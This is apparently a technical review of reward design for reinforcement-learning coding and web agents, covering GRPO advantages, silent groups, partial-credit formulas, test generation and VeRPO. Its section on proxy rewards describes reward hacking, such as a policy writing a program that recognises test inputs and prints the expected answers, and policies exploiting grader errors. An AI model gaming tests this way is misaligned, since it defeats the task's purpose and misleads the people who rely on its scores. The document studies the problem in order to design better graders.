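# Reward design for agents that do many kinds of task: partial correctness, code quality and the gaming of graders

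## What a reward has to do when an agent has many kinds of task

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that highly rated behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models use it to turn a text predictor into an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by writing code, running commands or clicking through a website. Reward design means deciding how to rate the attempts. Software repositories and airline booking pages do not come with a score as video games do, so someone has to build one, and a single agent may need a different score for each kind of task in its training.

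The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final output or last action. A *group* is a set of several rollouts that the training software samples for the same task. A *grader* turns a rollout into a score. It can be a test suite, a fixed rule, a learned model, or another language model acting as a judge. The *reward* is the number the training algorithm receives, made from one or more graders' scores. The *advantage* is how far a rollout's reward is above or below the average of its group.

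### One training update in numbers

Most current methods are policy-gradient methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, reduces what they have in common to a product of two factors. The first is the direction in which to move the model's parameters (its billions of adjustable numbers) to make a given output more likely. The second is a number for how good that output was. If this number is positive, the parameters move in that direction and the output becomes more likely. If it is negative, they move the opposite way, and if it is zero, they don't move.

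Where the number comes from is the main difference between the methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, uses a second large model that learns to predict rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without the second model and compares the rollouts of a group with one another:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward of one rollout, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. Every token (word fragment) in the rollout receives the same advantage A. As safeguards, training usually also caps how far one update can shift the probabilities and penalizes drifting from the starting model, though many recent runs omit the penalty.

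Suppose the policy writes four programs for a problem with ten tests, and they pass 10, 8, 3 and 0 of the tests. Under a *binary reward*, a program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

| Tests passed | Binary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 1.73 |
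| 8 of 10 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 of 10 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 0 of 10 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update makes the complete program more likely and the other three less likely. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation would get 1.5 and −0.5, with the same effect.) Real training does this on a much larger scale. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems, or 1,024 programs, in every update.

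In the table, the program that passes eight tests may be one typo away from correct, yet it gets the same downward push as the program that passes none.

The formula also removes the scale of the reward. If the best program had earned 0.01 instead of 1, with the others still at 0, the advantages would still be 1.73 and −0.58, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator. A trivial difference in reward, such as one from a bonus meant to have little influence, can therefore produce a full-sized update if it is the only difference in the group.

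The division also gives more weight to problems on which nearly all rollouts agree. A lone success has an advantage of 1.73 among four rollouts and 3.87 among sixteen. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for this reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that this has a drawback, because a problem on which only one rollout succeeds may be the hard case from which the model has most to learn.

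### When every rollout gets the same reward

Suppose no program passes every test, and the four programs pass 8, 3, 0 and 0 tests. Every binary reward is then 0, and so are the mean and standard deviation, which makes each advantage 0 divided by 0. The usual convention, stated in *TRCA* (2026), a method for long agent tasks, is to set all the advantages to zero. The group then contributes nothing to the update, although generating and testing its programs took as much computer time as for any other group. The same happens when all four programs pass every test.

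Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give this an exact form for binary rewards. If k of the G rollouts in a group succeed, the update on that task is

g = σ × (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

where s₊ is the average direction that makes the successful rollouts more likely and s₋ the same for the failures. The factor σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is largest when half the rollouts succeed and zero when they all agree. Bay and Yearick use the term "silent" for a group in the latter state, and if the policy solves a task with probability p, the chance of a silent group is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For a task that the policy solves one time in twenty, a group of eight is silent about 66% of the time.

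How common this is depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight and 32% of groups of sixteen are silent. About 11% of the problems stay silent at any group size they could test, because the model solved them in all 64 recorded attempts or in none. These figures are for one fixed model on mathematics and would differ for programming tasks, but the formula applies to any binary reward.

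Larger groups help, but a task with a 5% success rate needs a group of 69 rollouts before the average update comes within 5% of the size it approaches in large groups. DAPO instead discards groups that produce no update and samples replacements, which took 3.5 times as many samples in Bay and Yearick's simulation. Neither method helps with a task the policy never solves.

Tasks with many steps make the problem worse. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) analyses a simple chain of H steps in which a rollout succeeds only if every step is right. If the probability of getting each step right is ε, the chance of success is εᴴ. For a chain of twenty steps and ε = 0.9, the chance is 12%, and about 35% of groups of eight contain no success. At ε = 0.8, the chance is 1.2%, 91% of groups fail entirely, and it takes eleven groups on average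 to get one with a success. Real agents can often recover from a wrong step, so the chain is a harsh model, but the direction of the effect is not in doubt. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that around 40% of the rollouts in a training batch had zero advantage. These rollouts also made the update smaller, because the algorithm averages over the whole batch. If half the rollouts have zero advantage, the update is half as large as it would be without them.

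There is some evidence that the failures matter beyond the computing time they waste. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems on which no rollout was correct and found that it correlated strongly with worse relative performance across checkpoints (r = −0.86). This correlation doesn't establish the cause, because a model that is doing badly for some other reason will also fail more problems outright.

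### What a success check leaves out

A single success signal is sparse, and it also measures little besides success. A program can pass every test and still be slow, insecure or nearly unreadable. If two programs in a group pass, but one is short and clear while the other is tangled and takes a hundred times as long to run, both earn 1 and get the same advantage. If every program in the group passes, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about which was better.

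These are separate defects, and fixing one may not fix the other. A pass-rate reward, which pays the fraction of tests that a program passes, would distinguish the program with eight passes from the one with none, but it would not measure readability. A readability score could rank four failing programs by layout. Under GRPO, that ranking would produce full-size advantages, and the policy would learn to write tidy code that does not work.

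### Proxy reward and reward hacking

Both defects come from the gap between what designers want and what they can compute. The *proxy reward* is the reward used in training, as opposed to the intended result. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the difference for a task x and an output y as Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), where r\* is the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, and r̃ is the proxy. A proxy gives the same number to outputs that differ in ways people care about. Tests do this too, so they can be gamed even though they are objective. Wang and colleagues stress that tests are narrow, because they check a result and ignore how the model reached it.

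*Reward hacking* is getting a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Early in training, the reward and the agent's performance on the intended task usually improve together. Under stronger optimization, the policy moves towards unusual outputs, which may earn a high reward without serving the task's purpose.

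*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward and a true reward are "hackable" if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that cleans three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is harmless, since no choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. In this example, omitting rooms is safe as long as the omitted rooms are together worth no more than any single room the proxy includes.

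That is a useful way to think about a reward for correctness alone. Such a reward is tolerable where correctness outweighs everything it leaves out, and much less so where a slow or insecure program is worthless to its user. But Skalse and colleagues also prove that over the full set of stochastic policies, which include language models, a proxy is always hackable unless it is constant or equivalent to the true reward. The theorem shows that some change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one, but not that training will find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this standard is too strict to be useful. It would treat a reward unrelated to the aim as the wrong reward, and reserve the term "hacking" for cases in which the proxy was reasonable to begin with and the true reward falls below some threshold.

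### Three families of grader and three design questions

If every practical reward is a proxy, designers must choose among imperfect ones. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and sorts their graders into three families. *Tool-based checks* run a compiler, a test suite, or a coverage meter that records which lines of a program were reached, and they give the same result every time. *Comparison with a reference answer* measures how closely an output resembles a known good one in wording or structure, or how high the right item ranks. *Learned evaluators* are models that estimate qualities such as usefulness or readability, and their scores can drift as the underlying models change.

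In their survey, Masud and colleagues then ask three questions about any reward: which signal it uses, at what granularity, and how it combines several signals. For the signal, they advise starting from the most reliable check that the task allows. The score can apply to a whole program or repository session, or to single lines and steps, and they advise going no finer than the level at which the feedback is trustworthy. They also warn against weighted sums in which a good score for style or resemblance can make up for failed tests.

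Three tasks show how much the requirements for a reward can differ. Writing a single function is the easy case. Tests run quickly, so the natural basis for the reward is whether the finished program passes them. However, this reward gives the policy no guidance on problems it cannot solve, and it does not measure how readable the code is.

Bug repair in a large repository can also be checked with tests, which Masud and colleagues again regard as the most faithful signal. But the agent first has to find the fault among many files, then edit them without breaking anything else, and running the repository's tests after each rollout takes a lot of computation. Some systems reduce that computation. SWE-RL, for example, replaces the tests with a rule that scores how similar a patch is to a reference patch. This gives partial credit to near misses, but it can also mark down a correct fix that looks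 different from the reference and reward a wrong one that looks similar.

The survey does not cover web bookings, and the methods that suit code work badly for them. An airline's website has no test suite for "book the cheapest direct flight on Friday". A recorded sequence of clicks makes a poor reference, because many routes lead to the same reservation. A language-model judge can assess the final page, but its verdict is a learned estimate. The most dependable check is probably to inspect the site's records for a reservation with the right passenger, date and price. This yields one bit of information after perhaps twenty steps, which brings back the silent groups of the chain example. The check is also still a proxy, because if it looks only for the correct reservation, it gives full reward to a rollout that also booked a second, unwanted flight.

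## From test results to a score: how programs are graded

Programs are easier to check than bookings, because a grader can run them on inputs with known answers. The software that does this, the *test harness*, takes the text of a rollout and returns a pass or fail for each test. A formula then turns these results into a reward. If the results are wrong, the reward will mislead the policy whatever the formula. Even when they are accurate, a poor formula can discard most of the information in them.

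### From text to a list of passes and fails

The policy's output mixes code with reasoning and explanation, so the harness must first find the program. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to revise their own programs, requires exactly one complete code block after the reasoning and rejects any output that repeats a string of 32 or more characters at least eight times. A rollout that breaks these rules loses 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1.

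Next, the harness runs the code in isolation, because a generated program may delete files, fill the memory or never stop. The COBALT harness runs each test in its own process inside a sandbox, a sealed environment that protects the rest of the machine. Each processor core has 4 GB of memory, and a test that takes longer than 4 seconds counts as failed. Grading takes about ten seconds on average.

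The harness then compares the program's output with the expected output. Some tests call a function and check its return value. Tests from programming contests instead feed text to the program and check what it prints, which leaves less room for small deviations. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives the example of a task that asks for twice the input number. For the input 7, a program that prints "Result: 14" instead of "14" fails, and so does one that computes 14 but never prints it. The paper also reports that, among open models' failed programs on contest problems, about 60% printed wrong output, 25% printed nothing, 8% ran out of time, 5% crashed and 2% ran out of memory.

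The time limit stops endless loops, and it can also fail programs that are correct but too slow. Suppose a problem allows lists of 100,000 numbers. A program that compares every pair needs billions of steps and runs out of time, while one that sorts the list first needs a few million. If the tests contain only short lists, however, both programs pass.

When the policy may revise its program, designers also have to decide how much to reveal about the tests. COBALT makes the four easiest tests of each problem public and hides the rest. After a failed attempt, the harness shows the policy one public test that its program failed. The reward depends on the hidden tests, so a program that passes only the public ones gains little.

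Running tests on this scale takes a lot of time. *MiMo* (2025), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that each training iteration involved grading programs for thousands of problems, some with hundreds of tests. In a simple implementation, the graphics processors were idle for 69% of the time spent on rollouts and grading. Running the tests in the background on separate servers and scheduling the rollouts better cut this to 28%.

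To save time, some developers replace tests with static checks, which examine code without executing it. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, found that running tests nearly doubled training time for two conventional code models. The extra time was worthwhile for one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder, on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python tasks. Its score rose from 88.4% to 91.5% with a test-based reward but fell to 85.4% with static checks. The other model, Seed-Coder, scored about the same with either reward.

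### Tests for repository tasks

To grade a bug repair, the harness takes a copy of the repository with the fault still in it, applies the agent's edits and runs the project's own tests. It then checks the results against two lists of tests. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, compiled these lists by running each project's tests before and after the developers' own repair. The first list holds the tests that failed before the repair and passed after it, which show whether the agent fixed the reported fault. The second holds the tests that passed both times, which show whether the agent broke something else. An attempt succeeds only if every test on both lists passes.

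Often, many more tests must keep passing than must start to pass, which makes a plain pass rate misleading. Suppose 3 tests must start to pass and 200 must keep passing. An agent that changes nothing passes 200 of the 203 tests and scores 98.5%. An agent that repairs the fault but breaks 5 other tests passes 198 and scores 97.5%, so doing nothing earns a higher reward.

Repository tests can also be too specific. The tests that a repair must turn from failing to passing often come from the developers' own fix, and they may require a function name or an error message that isn't in the bug report. A correct repair that uses a different name or message then fails.

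### Wrong programs that pass and right programs that fail

A test suite can misgrade programs even when nobody tampers with the tests, a problem covered in a later section. It accepts a wrong program if no test triggers the fault. It rejects a correct one if a test's expected answer is wrong, if the problem has several valid answers and the test allows only one, or if the time limit is too tight.

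Thin test suites make the first error common. In *Themis*, a 2026 AAAI paper, Ye, Liu and colleagues examined a cleaned version of TACO, a large collection of contest problems, and found that about 40% of the problems had five tests or fewer. They distinguish false positives, which are wrong programs that pass, from slow positives, which are correct but inefficient programs that pass because no test is demanding enough.

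False positives also create the silent groups described in the previous section. When Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 random problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset, nearly every program soon passed, so the average reward approached 1 and the model hardly changed. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, rose only from 15.9% to 16.4%. Removing the easiest problems and those with too few tests raised the score to 17.5%, and improving the tests for the remaining problems raised it to 19.4%.

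Correct programs that fail tests are a particular problem for a binary reward. If each test has an independent 2% chance of containing a wrong answer, a suite of 20 tests has a 33% chance of containing at least one. In that case, a correct program earns 0, and only programs that reproduce the mistake can earn 1. A pass-rate reward penalizes correct programs less, since they still earn 0.95 if one of the 20 tests is wrong.

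Dataset builders guard against this by running known solutions. Chen and colleagues sampled up to 16 published solutions for each TACO problem and kept the problem only if it had at least eight tests and at least one sampled solution passed them all. The MiMo team removed any problem whose reference solution failed a test. If a problem had no reference solution, the team removed it when strong models could not pass a single test in 16 attempts. This last rule may also discard problems that are sound but very hard.

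Wrong tests also do harm when models use them as feedback. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected answers of two public tests and let models revise their programs in response to failures. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended with fewer correct programs than they started with. The score of one Qwen3 model trained with COBALT fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over eight revisions. When its training also included examples with swapped answers, its score rose by 2.8 points over the same number of revisions.

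### Generating tests and checking them

Contest sites supply only a limited number of problems with good tests, so developers have language models write more. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) began with 124,006 programming questions from existing datasets. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, rewrote each question more clearly and wrote about 20 tests for it, with expected answers. Many of these answers were wrong. A stronger model therefore wrote a program for each question, and Zeng and colleagues deleted every test that the program failed. They then dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests. This left 87,149 questions and cut the number of tests from about 2.26 million to 1.38 million.

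The filter removes tests that disagree with one program. If that program is wrong, the filter deletes correct tests and keeps those that share the program's mistake. Zeng and colleagues evaluated the filter indirectly. They trained models to predict which programs would pass the tests, then used those models to pick the best of 16 programs. Filtering the tests raised the average score over several benchmarks slightly, from 45.2% to 47.7% for programs by a Llama model and from 56.6% to 57.6% for programs by a Qwen model.

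Using the generated tests directly as a binary reward raised the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from an average of 44.4% to 52.3% in only 80 training steps. With the learned prediction model as the grader, the average reached 49.1%. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the policy exploited the grader's errors.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, studied how the number of unit tests affects the selection of correct programs. For each problem, they had one model write 200 programs and another write 100 unit tests, each of which can contain several cases. They then chose the program that passed the most tests. Using more tests from GPT-4o raised the share of problems solved by 11 points for programs by Llama3-8B and by 5 points for those by the larger Llama3-70B. The gains were largest on hard problems.

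Ma and colleagues also trained CodeRM-8B, a small model that only writes tests, and measured its errors.

| | One unit test | Vote of 100 unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 38.6% | 22.7% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 11.2% | 16.5% |
| Verdicts that are right | 69.6% | 80.5% |

More tests gave a better signal overall, mainly because the vote overruled tests that wrongly rejected correct programs. The vote also let a few more wrong programs through. A binary reward that requires a program to pass all 100 tests has no such vote, so a single bad test can reject a correct program, and adding unreliable tests makes this more likely. The measurements also come from choosing among finished programs, whereas in training the policy adapts to the tests and may learn to pass them with wrong programs. There are hints of this problem in these experiments too. In one setting, results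 fell as the number of candidate programs grew, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong programs that happen to pass the tests.

Themis avoids the main source of wrong answers by never asking a model for them. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the problem and writes a validator, a small program that checks whether an input obeys the stated limits, for example that a list has at most 50 entries.
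2. The model writes a generator, a program that produces ordinary, extreme and complicated inputs.
3. The validator removes illegal inputs, and a reference solution that is known to be correct computes the expected outputs for the rest.

This works only for problems that already have a correct solution. The third step removes between a quarter and half of the generated tests.

To evaluate the tests, Ye and colleagues had models of different sizes imitate programmers of different skill and collected the wrong programs. The original TACO tests caught 89.3% of them. Themis tests caught 95.6% when the large model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the generators, but only 87.3% when a 3-billion-parameter model did. Because running every test in training would take too much computation, Ye and colleagues kept only about 20 per problem. They favoured tests that exposed errors, along with the longest and shortest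 inputs. The reduced suites still caught 94.7%, though this figure may be too high because they selected and evaluated the tests with the same kind of synthetic wrong program. The detection rate also doesn't measure how often correct programs fail the tests.

The better tests also improved training results. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scored 15.9% on LiveCodeBench before this training, 18.7% after training with the original TACO tests, and 20.1% after training with the Themis tests.

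### Formulas for partial credit

A binary reward reduces the harness's list of test results to a single bit. The alternatives below keep more of that information. T is the number of tests, k is the number the program passes, and P = k/T.

| Scheme | Reward |
|---|---|
| Binary | 1 if k = T, otherwise 0 |
| Pass rate | k/T |
| Stage credit | 0 for a syntax error, 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, 0.6 + 0.4k/T once some tests pass |
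| Weighted tests | total weight of the passed tests, divided by the total weight of all tests |
| Difficulty groups, soft | each group of tests has a fixed score, which its tests share equally; the program earns the shares of the tests it passes |
| Difficulty groups, strict | the program earns a group's score only if it passes all tests in that group and in every easier group |
| Coarse steps plus improvement | 1 if P = 1, 0.2 if P is at least 0.5, 0 if P is above 0, −0.1 if P = 0; plus 0.1 × (P − best earlier P) |

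The four programs from the previous section, which pass 10, 8, 3 and 0 of ten tests, show how changing the formula affects the score. The last two columns use the coarse steps without the improvement term.

| Tests passed | Binary: advantage | Pass rate: reward | Pass rate: advantage | Coarse steps: reward | Coarse steps: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.0 | 1.68 |
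| 8 | −0.58 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.2 | −0.17 |
| 3 | −0.58 | 0.3 | −0.57 | 0.0 | −0.64 |
| 0 | −0.58 | 0.0 | −1.33 | −0.1 | −0.87 |

The pass rate separates the three failing programs, as intended. But the update now also makes the program that passes eight tests more likely, even though it is wrong, and the push towards the complete solution shrinks from 1.73 to 1.20. The next section discusses whether this helps or harms the final model.

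**Stage credit.** SecureCodeRL's scheme is meant for policies so weak that almost no program passes any test. It rewards milestones, so a program with a missing print statement scores higher than one that does not parse. Under GRPO, the stages matter less than they seem to. If all four example programs print something, their rewards are 1, 0.92, 0.72 and 0.6. These are the pass rates, shrunk and shifted upwards. GRPO removes both the shift and the scale, so the advantages are exactly those of the pass-rate column.

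The stages do matter when some programs fail to parse, run or print. If one program in a group has a syntax error, one crashes, one runs but prints nothing and one prints a wrong answer, their rewards are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the last program gets an advantage of 1.34. This advantage is useful if the program was a serious attempt, but a program that ignores its input and always prints "0" gets the same 0.6 reward.

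The evidence for the scheme is slight. Sijwali and Saha, who trained with PPO and added a security score, tested each model on 20 problems. Before reinforcement learning, 45% of programs had valid syntax. After it, the share was 60% in the best of three training runs but only 15% and 25% in the other two. The best run also produced the only program that passed any test. Sijwali and Saha did not compare the scheme with a binary reward, so the gain may come from that run's longer training.

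**Weights for difficulty.** A pass rate counts all tests equally, although some are much harder to pass than others. Suppose a problem has eight easy tests and two hard ones. Program X passes the eight easy tests, and program Y passes six easy tests and both hard ones, so both have a pass rate of 0.8. If each hard test has a weight of 4 and each easy test a weight of 1, the total weight is 16. X scores 8/16 = 0.5 and Y scores 14/16 = 0.875.

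*X-Coder* (2026) describes two simple rules for weighting tests. One gives weights from 1 to 4 to ordinary, complex, boundary and stress tests. The other sorts the tests by the size of their input files and gives the smallest quarter a weight of 1 and the largest a weight of 4. Li and colleagues measure difficulty instead. They ran solutions from three models of different ability, recorded how often the solutions passed each test and divided each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard thirds.

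MiMo also sorts tests by how often models pass them, but it scores them in groups, imitating the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for each subtask they complete. If the easy and hard groups are each worth 0.5, the soft version gives X 0.5 and Y 0.875, the same as a weight of 4. The strict version still gives X 0.5, but Y gets 0, because failing two easy tests loses it both groups' scores. The strict version makes sense if failing an easy test reveals a basic misunderstanding, since Y's success on the hard tests is then probably luck. But if the failure comes from a small slip in an otherwise sound method, the strict version gives the more promising program the lower score.

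**Credit for improvement.** COBALT's policy receives its earlier attempts as input, so its reward can include improvement over them. Suppose the best earlier program passed 50% of the tests. A revision that passes 80% earns 0.2 for correctness and 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03 for improvement. A revision that passes 30% earns 0 for correctness and loses 0.02 for doing worse than the earlier program.

Chen and colleagues chose the coarse steps because, in early trials with the raw pass rate, models learned to keep producing partly correct programs. In the table of advantages, the program with eight passes gets a slightly negative advantage instead of 0.69 when the group contains a complete solution. This protection disappears when no program is complete. If the four programs pass 8, 3, 0 and 0 tests, the rewards are 0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1, and GRPO again turns a deliberately small reward into a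 large advantage, 1.63 for the first program.

The improvement term also doesn't reward progress as such, because all rollouts in a COBALT group continue from the same earlier attempts. They share the same best earlier pass rate, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean, leaving only a small bonus of 0.1 × P. COBALT gives another bonus of up to 0.1, mostly for longer reasoning. A revision that raises the pass rate from 0.5 to 0.9 gains only 0.04 from the improvement term, so within one step of the correctness score, length can affect the reward more than passed tests do.

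### VeRPO and the weight of numbers

Giving hard tests more weight may not be enough if easy tests greatly outnumber them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed this problem in *Beyond Binary* and designed a reward, VeRPO (verifiable dense reward policy optimization), to correct it.

Let ρ be the share of a group's programs that pass a given test. Before training, most tests were already easy for the open model Qwen3-8B. On 53% of TACO problems, more than nine in ten tests had a ρ above 0.8, and the figures for two other collections were 58% and 57%. As training went on, ρ rose above 0.8 for more tests.

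Now take any reward that adds up weights for passed tests, r = Σ wⱼpⱼ, where pⱼ is 1 if the program passes test j and 0 otherwise. The average reward of the group is Σ wⱼρⱼ. Subtracting it gives the advantage, here without GRPO's division:

A = Σ wⱼ(pⱼ − ρⱼ)

If 95% of programs pass a test, passing it adds only 0.05 of its weight to the advantage, and failing it subtracts 0.95. When there are a hundred such tests, the ones a program happens to miss can outweigh any progress on a hard test. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this *cardinality bias*, because the influence of the easy tests comes from their number.

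In one of their examples, a problem has 100 easy tests with a pass rate of ρ = 0.95 and one hard test with ρ = 0.2. The weights w = e^(−2ρ) already favour harder tests, giving 0.150 for each easy test and 0.670 for the hard one. A program that passes 90 easy tests and the hard one gets a reward of 14.17. The group average is 14.38, so the program's advantage is −0.21, with +0.54 from the hard test and −0.75 from the easy tests. Training therefore makes this program less likely, even though it passes a test that four out of five programs fail.

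The case for VeRPO depends on the view that many easy tests check nearly the same thing, so failing ten of them may reflect a single fault. One could still argue that the program deserves its score, since it missed ten easy tests and the average program missed five.

VeRPO therefore divides each weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty:

wⱼ = e^(−2ρⱼ) / (Nⱼ + δ), with Nⱼ = Σᵢ exp(−(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)² / 2σ²)

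The sum N runs over all tests of the problem. A test with the same ρ as test j adds 1 to N, and a test with a very different ρ adds almost nothing. The width σ is half the standard deviation of the ρ values, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, N is about 100 for each easy test and 1 for the hard test. The weight of each easy test falls to 0.0015, and the weight of the hard test stays at 0.67. The program now earns 0.81 against an average of 0.28, so its advantage is +0.53.

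Suppose ρ is 0.9 for each of the eight easy tests and 0.2 for each of the two hard ones. Each hard test then weighs about 16 times as much as an easy one, and program X scores 0.17 while program Y scores 0.79. This resembles MiMo's soft groups, which also fix a group's total regardless of how many tests it contains. But VeRPO recomputes ρ from the current rollouts, so a test loses weight as the policy learns to pass it.

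The second part of VeRPO is a reward for passing all the tests. In the main experiments, the policy has up to four attempts at a problem. A rollout whose final program passes every test after n attempts receives 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.95 for success on the first attempt and 0.81 on the fourth. VeRPO subtracts the group mean from each of the two rewards and adds the resulting advantages. Each attempt has its own partial-credit advantage, while all attempts in a rollout share the advantage from the final outcome.

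Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 TACO problems, with ten rollouts per problem. VeRPO's average score on six benchmarks was higher than that of GRPO with a binary reward, by 3.12 points with several attempts and by 1.26 points with one. The largest gain, on Codeforces contest problems, was 8.83 points in pass@1, the estimated chance that a single rollout solves the problem. The share of silent groups fell from between 60% and 70% to below 25% for most of the training. The extra calculation took a tenth of a second per update.

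Tests of the separate parts, again on Codeforces with several attempts, show where the gain comes from.

| Reward | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Binary reward with GRPO | 31.61 |
| Pass rate alone | 29.41 |
| Difficulty weights alone | 35.23 |
| Density-corrected weights alone | 37.62 |
| VeRPO's all-tests reward alone | 34.68 |
| All-tests reward and pass rate | 35.75 |
| All-tests reward and difficulty weights | 35.11 |
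| All-tests reward and density-corrected weights (VeRPO) | 40.44 |

About three of the 8.83 points come from something other than partial credit, since VeRPO's all-tests reward reaches 34.68 without it. The discount for extra attempts is one likely source. Adding a plain pass rate or plain difficulty weights to that reward changes the score by about a point or less, while adding the density-corrected weights raises it by almost six. This supports the diagnosis of cardinality bias, at least for contest problems with long test suites. The VeRPO paper does not test the density-corrected weights on repositories, where having a handful of tests that must start to pass among hundreds that must keep passing is an extreme case of the same imbalance.

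Weighting by difficulty also makes a bad test more harmful. If a test contains a wrong answer, hardly any program passes it, and a formula based only on pass rates will rate it as very hard. Suppose one program in a group of ten reproduces the wrong answer by accident, and no other test has a similar ρ. VeRPO then gives that test a weight of about 0.82, nearly as much as the 0.95 for solving the whole problem at the first attempt. MiMo's rule of discarding problems whose reference solution fails a test removes this danger, and VeRPO's training problems came from a verified subset of TACO.

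## When partial credit speeds learning and when it stalls it

A program that passes eight tests out of ten may be one small correction away from a full solution, or it may rest on an idea that can never pass the other two. A pass-rate reward scores both the same and can make either more likely. Partial credit helps if the policy later learns to repair such programs, because it gives the policy a start on problems where a binary reward would have provided no signal. Otherwise, it trains the policy to keep writing programs that fail two tests.

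### The same training with two rewards

Li and colleagues compared the two rewards in otherwise identical runs. They trained on 3,521 problems from LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench for 768 updates, with 16 rollouts per problem, and tested the models on 403 later problems. They trained three models with GRPO and one of them also with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 programs solves the problem.

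| Starting model and method | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

A difference of 0.3 points is about one problem in 403, so three of the four pass@1 comparisons are ties, and the fourth favours the binary reward. At pass@16 the binary reward leads in all four comparisons, by seven to nine problems. Any one of these gaps could be chance. Four gaps in the same direction are harder to dismiss, though all four come from the same test problems.

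The pass-rate reward sped up early training under GRPO, but the lead faded. Under RLOO, it gave little early lead. Li and colleagues suspect that GRPO, by dividing by the standard deviation, enlarges the updates from partly correct programs while fully correct ones are scarce.

An early lead could still be worth having in a short run. *X-Coder*, whose training lasted only 270 updates, gives a reward of five times the pass rate and deducts 2 for code that does not compile, on the grounds that training converges faster with a continuous reward. Mistral also tried rewarding the pass rate, but dropped the idea. In *Magistral*, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with and without partial credit. With partial credit, they discarded only a third as much data because the rewards did not differ, and training ran faster. But the model finished 2%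 lower on LiveCodeBench, and the length of its reasoning grew more slowly. They suggest that partial rewards may send a false signal to incorrect solutions.

In the main GRPO runs of Li and colleagues, partial credit did not bring hard problems within reach, as it should have if silent groups were holding the policy back on them. Both trained models solved the same 2,650 training problems at least once and failed the same 774. They disagreed on only 97.

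Two refinements did no better. Giving hard tests more weight gave 40.4 for pass@1 and 55.3 for pass@16. The weights imitate MiMo's, whose details are not public. Using the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 updates and the binary reward after that gave 40.6 and 57.8, practically the same as using the binary reward throughout.

The policy gained nothing lasting from the pass-rate reward, even though the reward was not close to binary in practice. Among groups whose programs did not all earn the same reward, 77.5% contained at least three different rewards, and 47% of the programs in them had passed some tests but not all.

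### Where the update points when no program is complete

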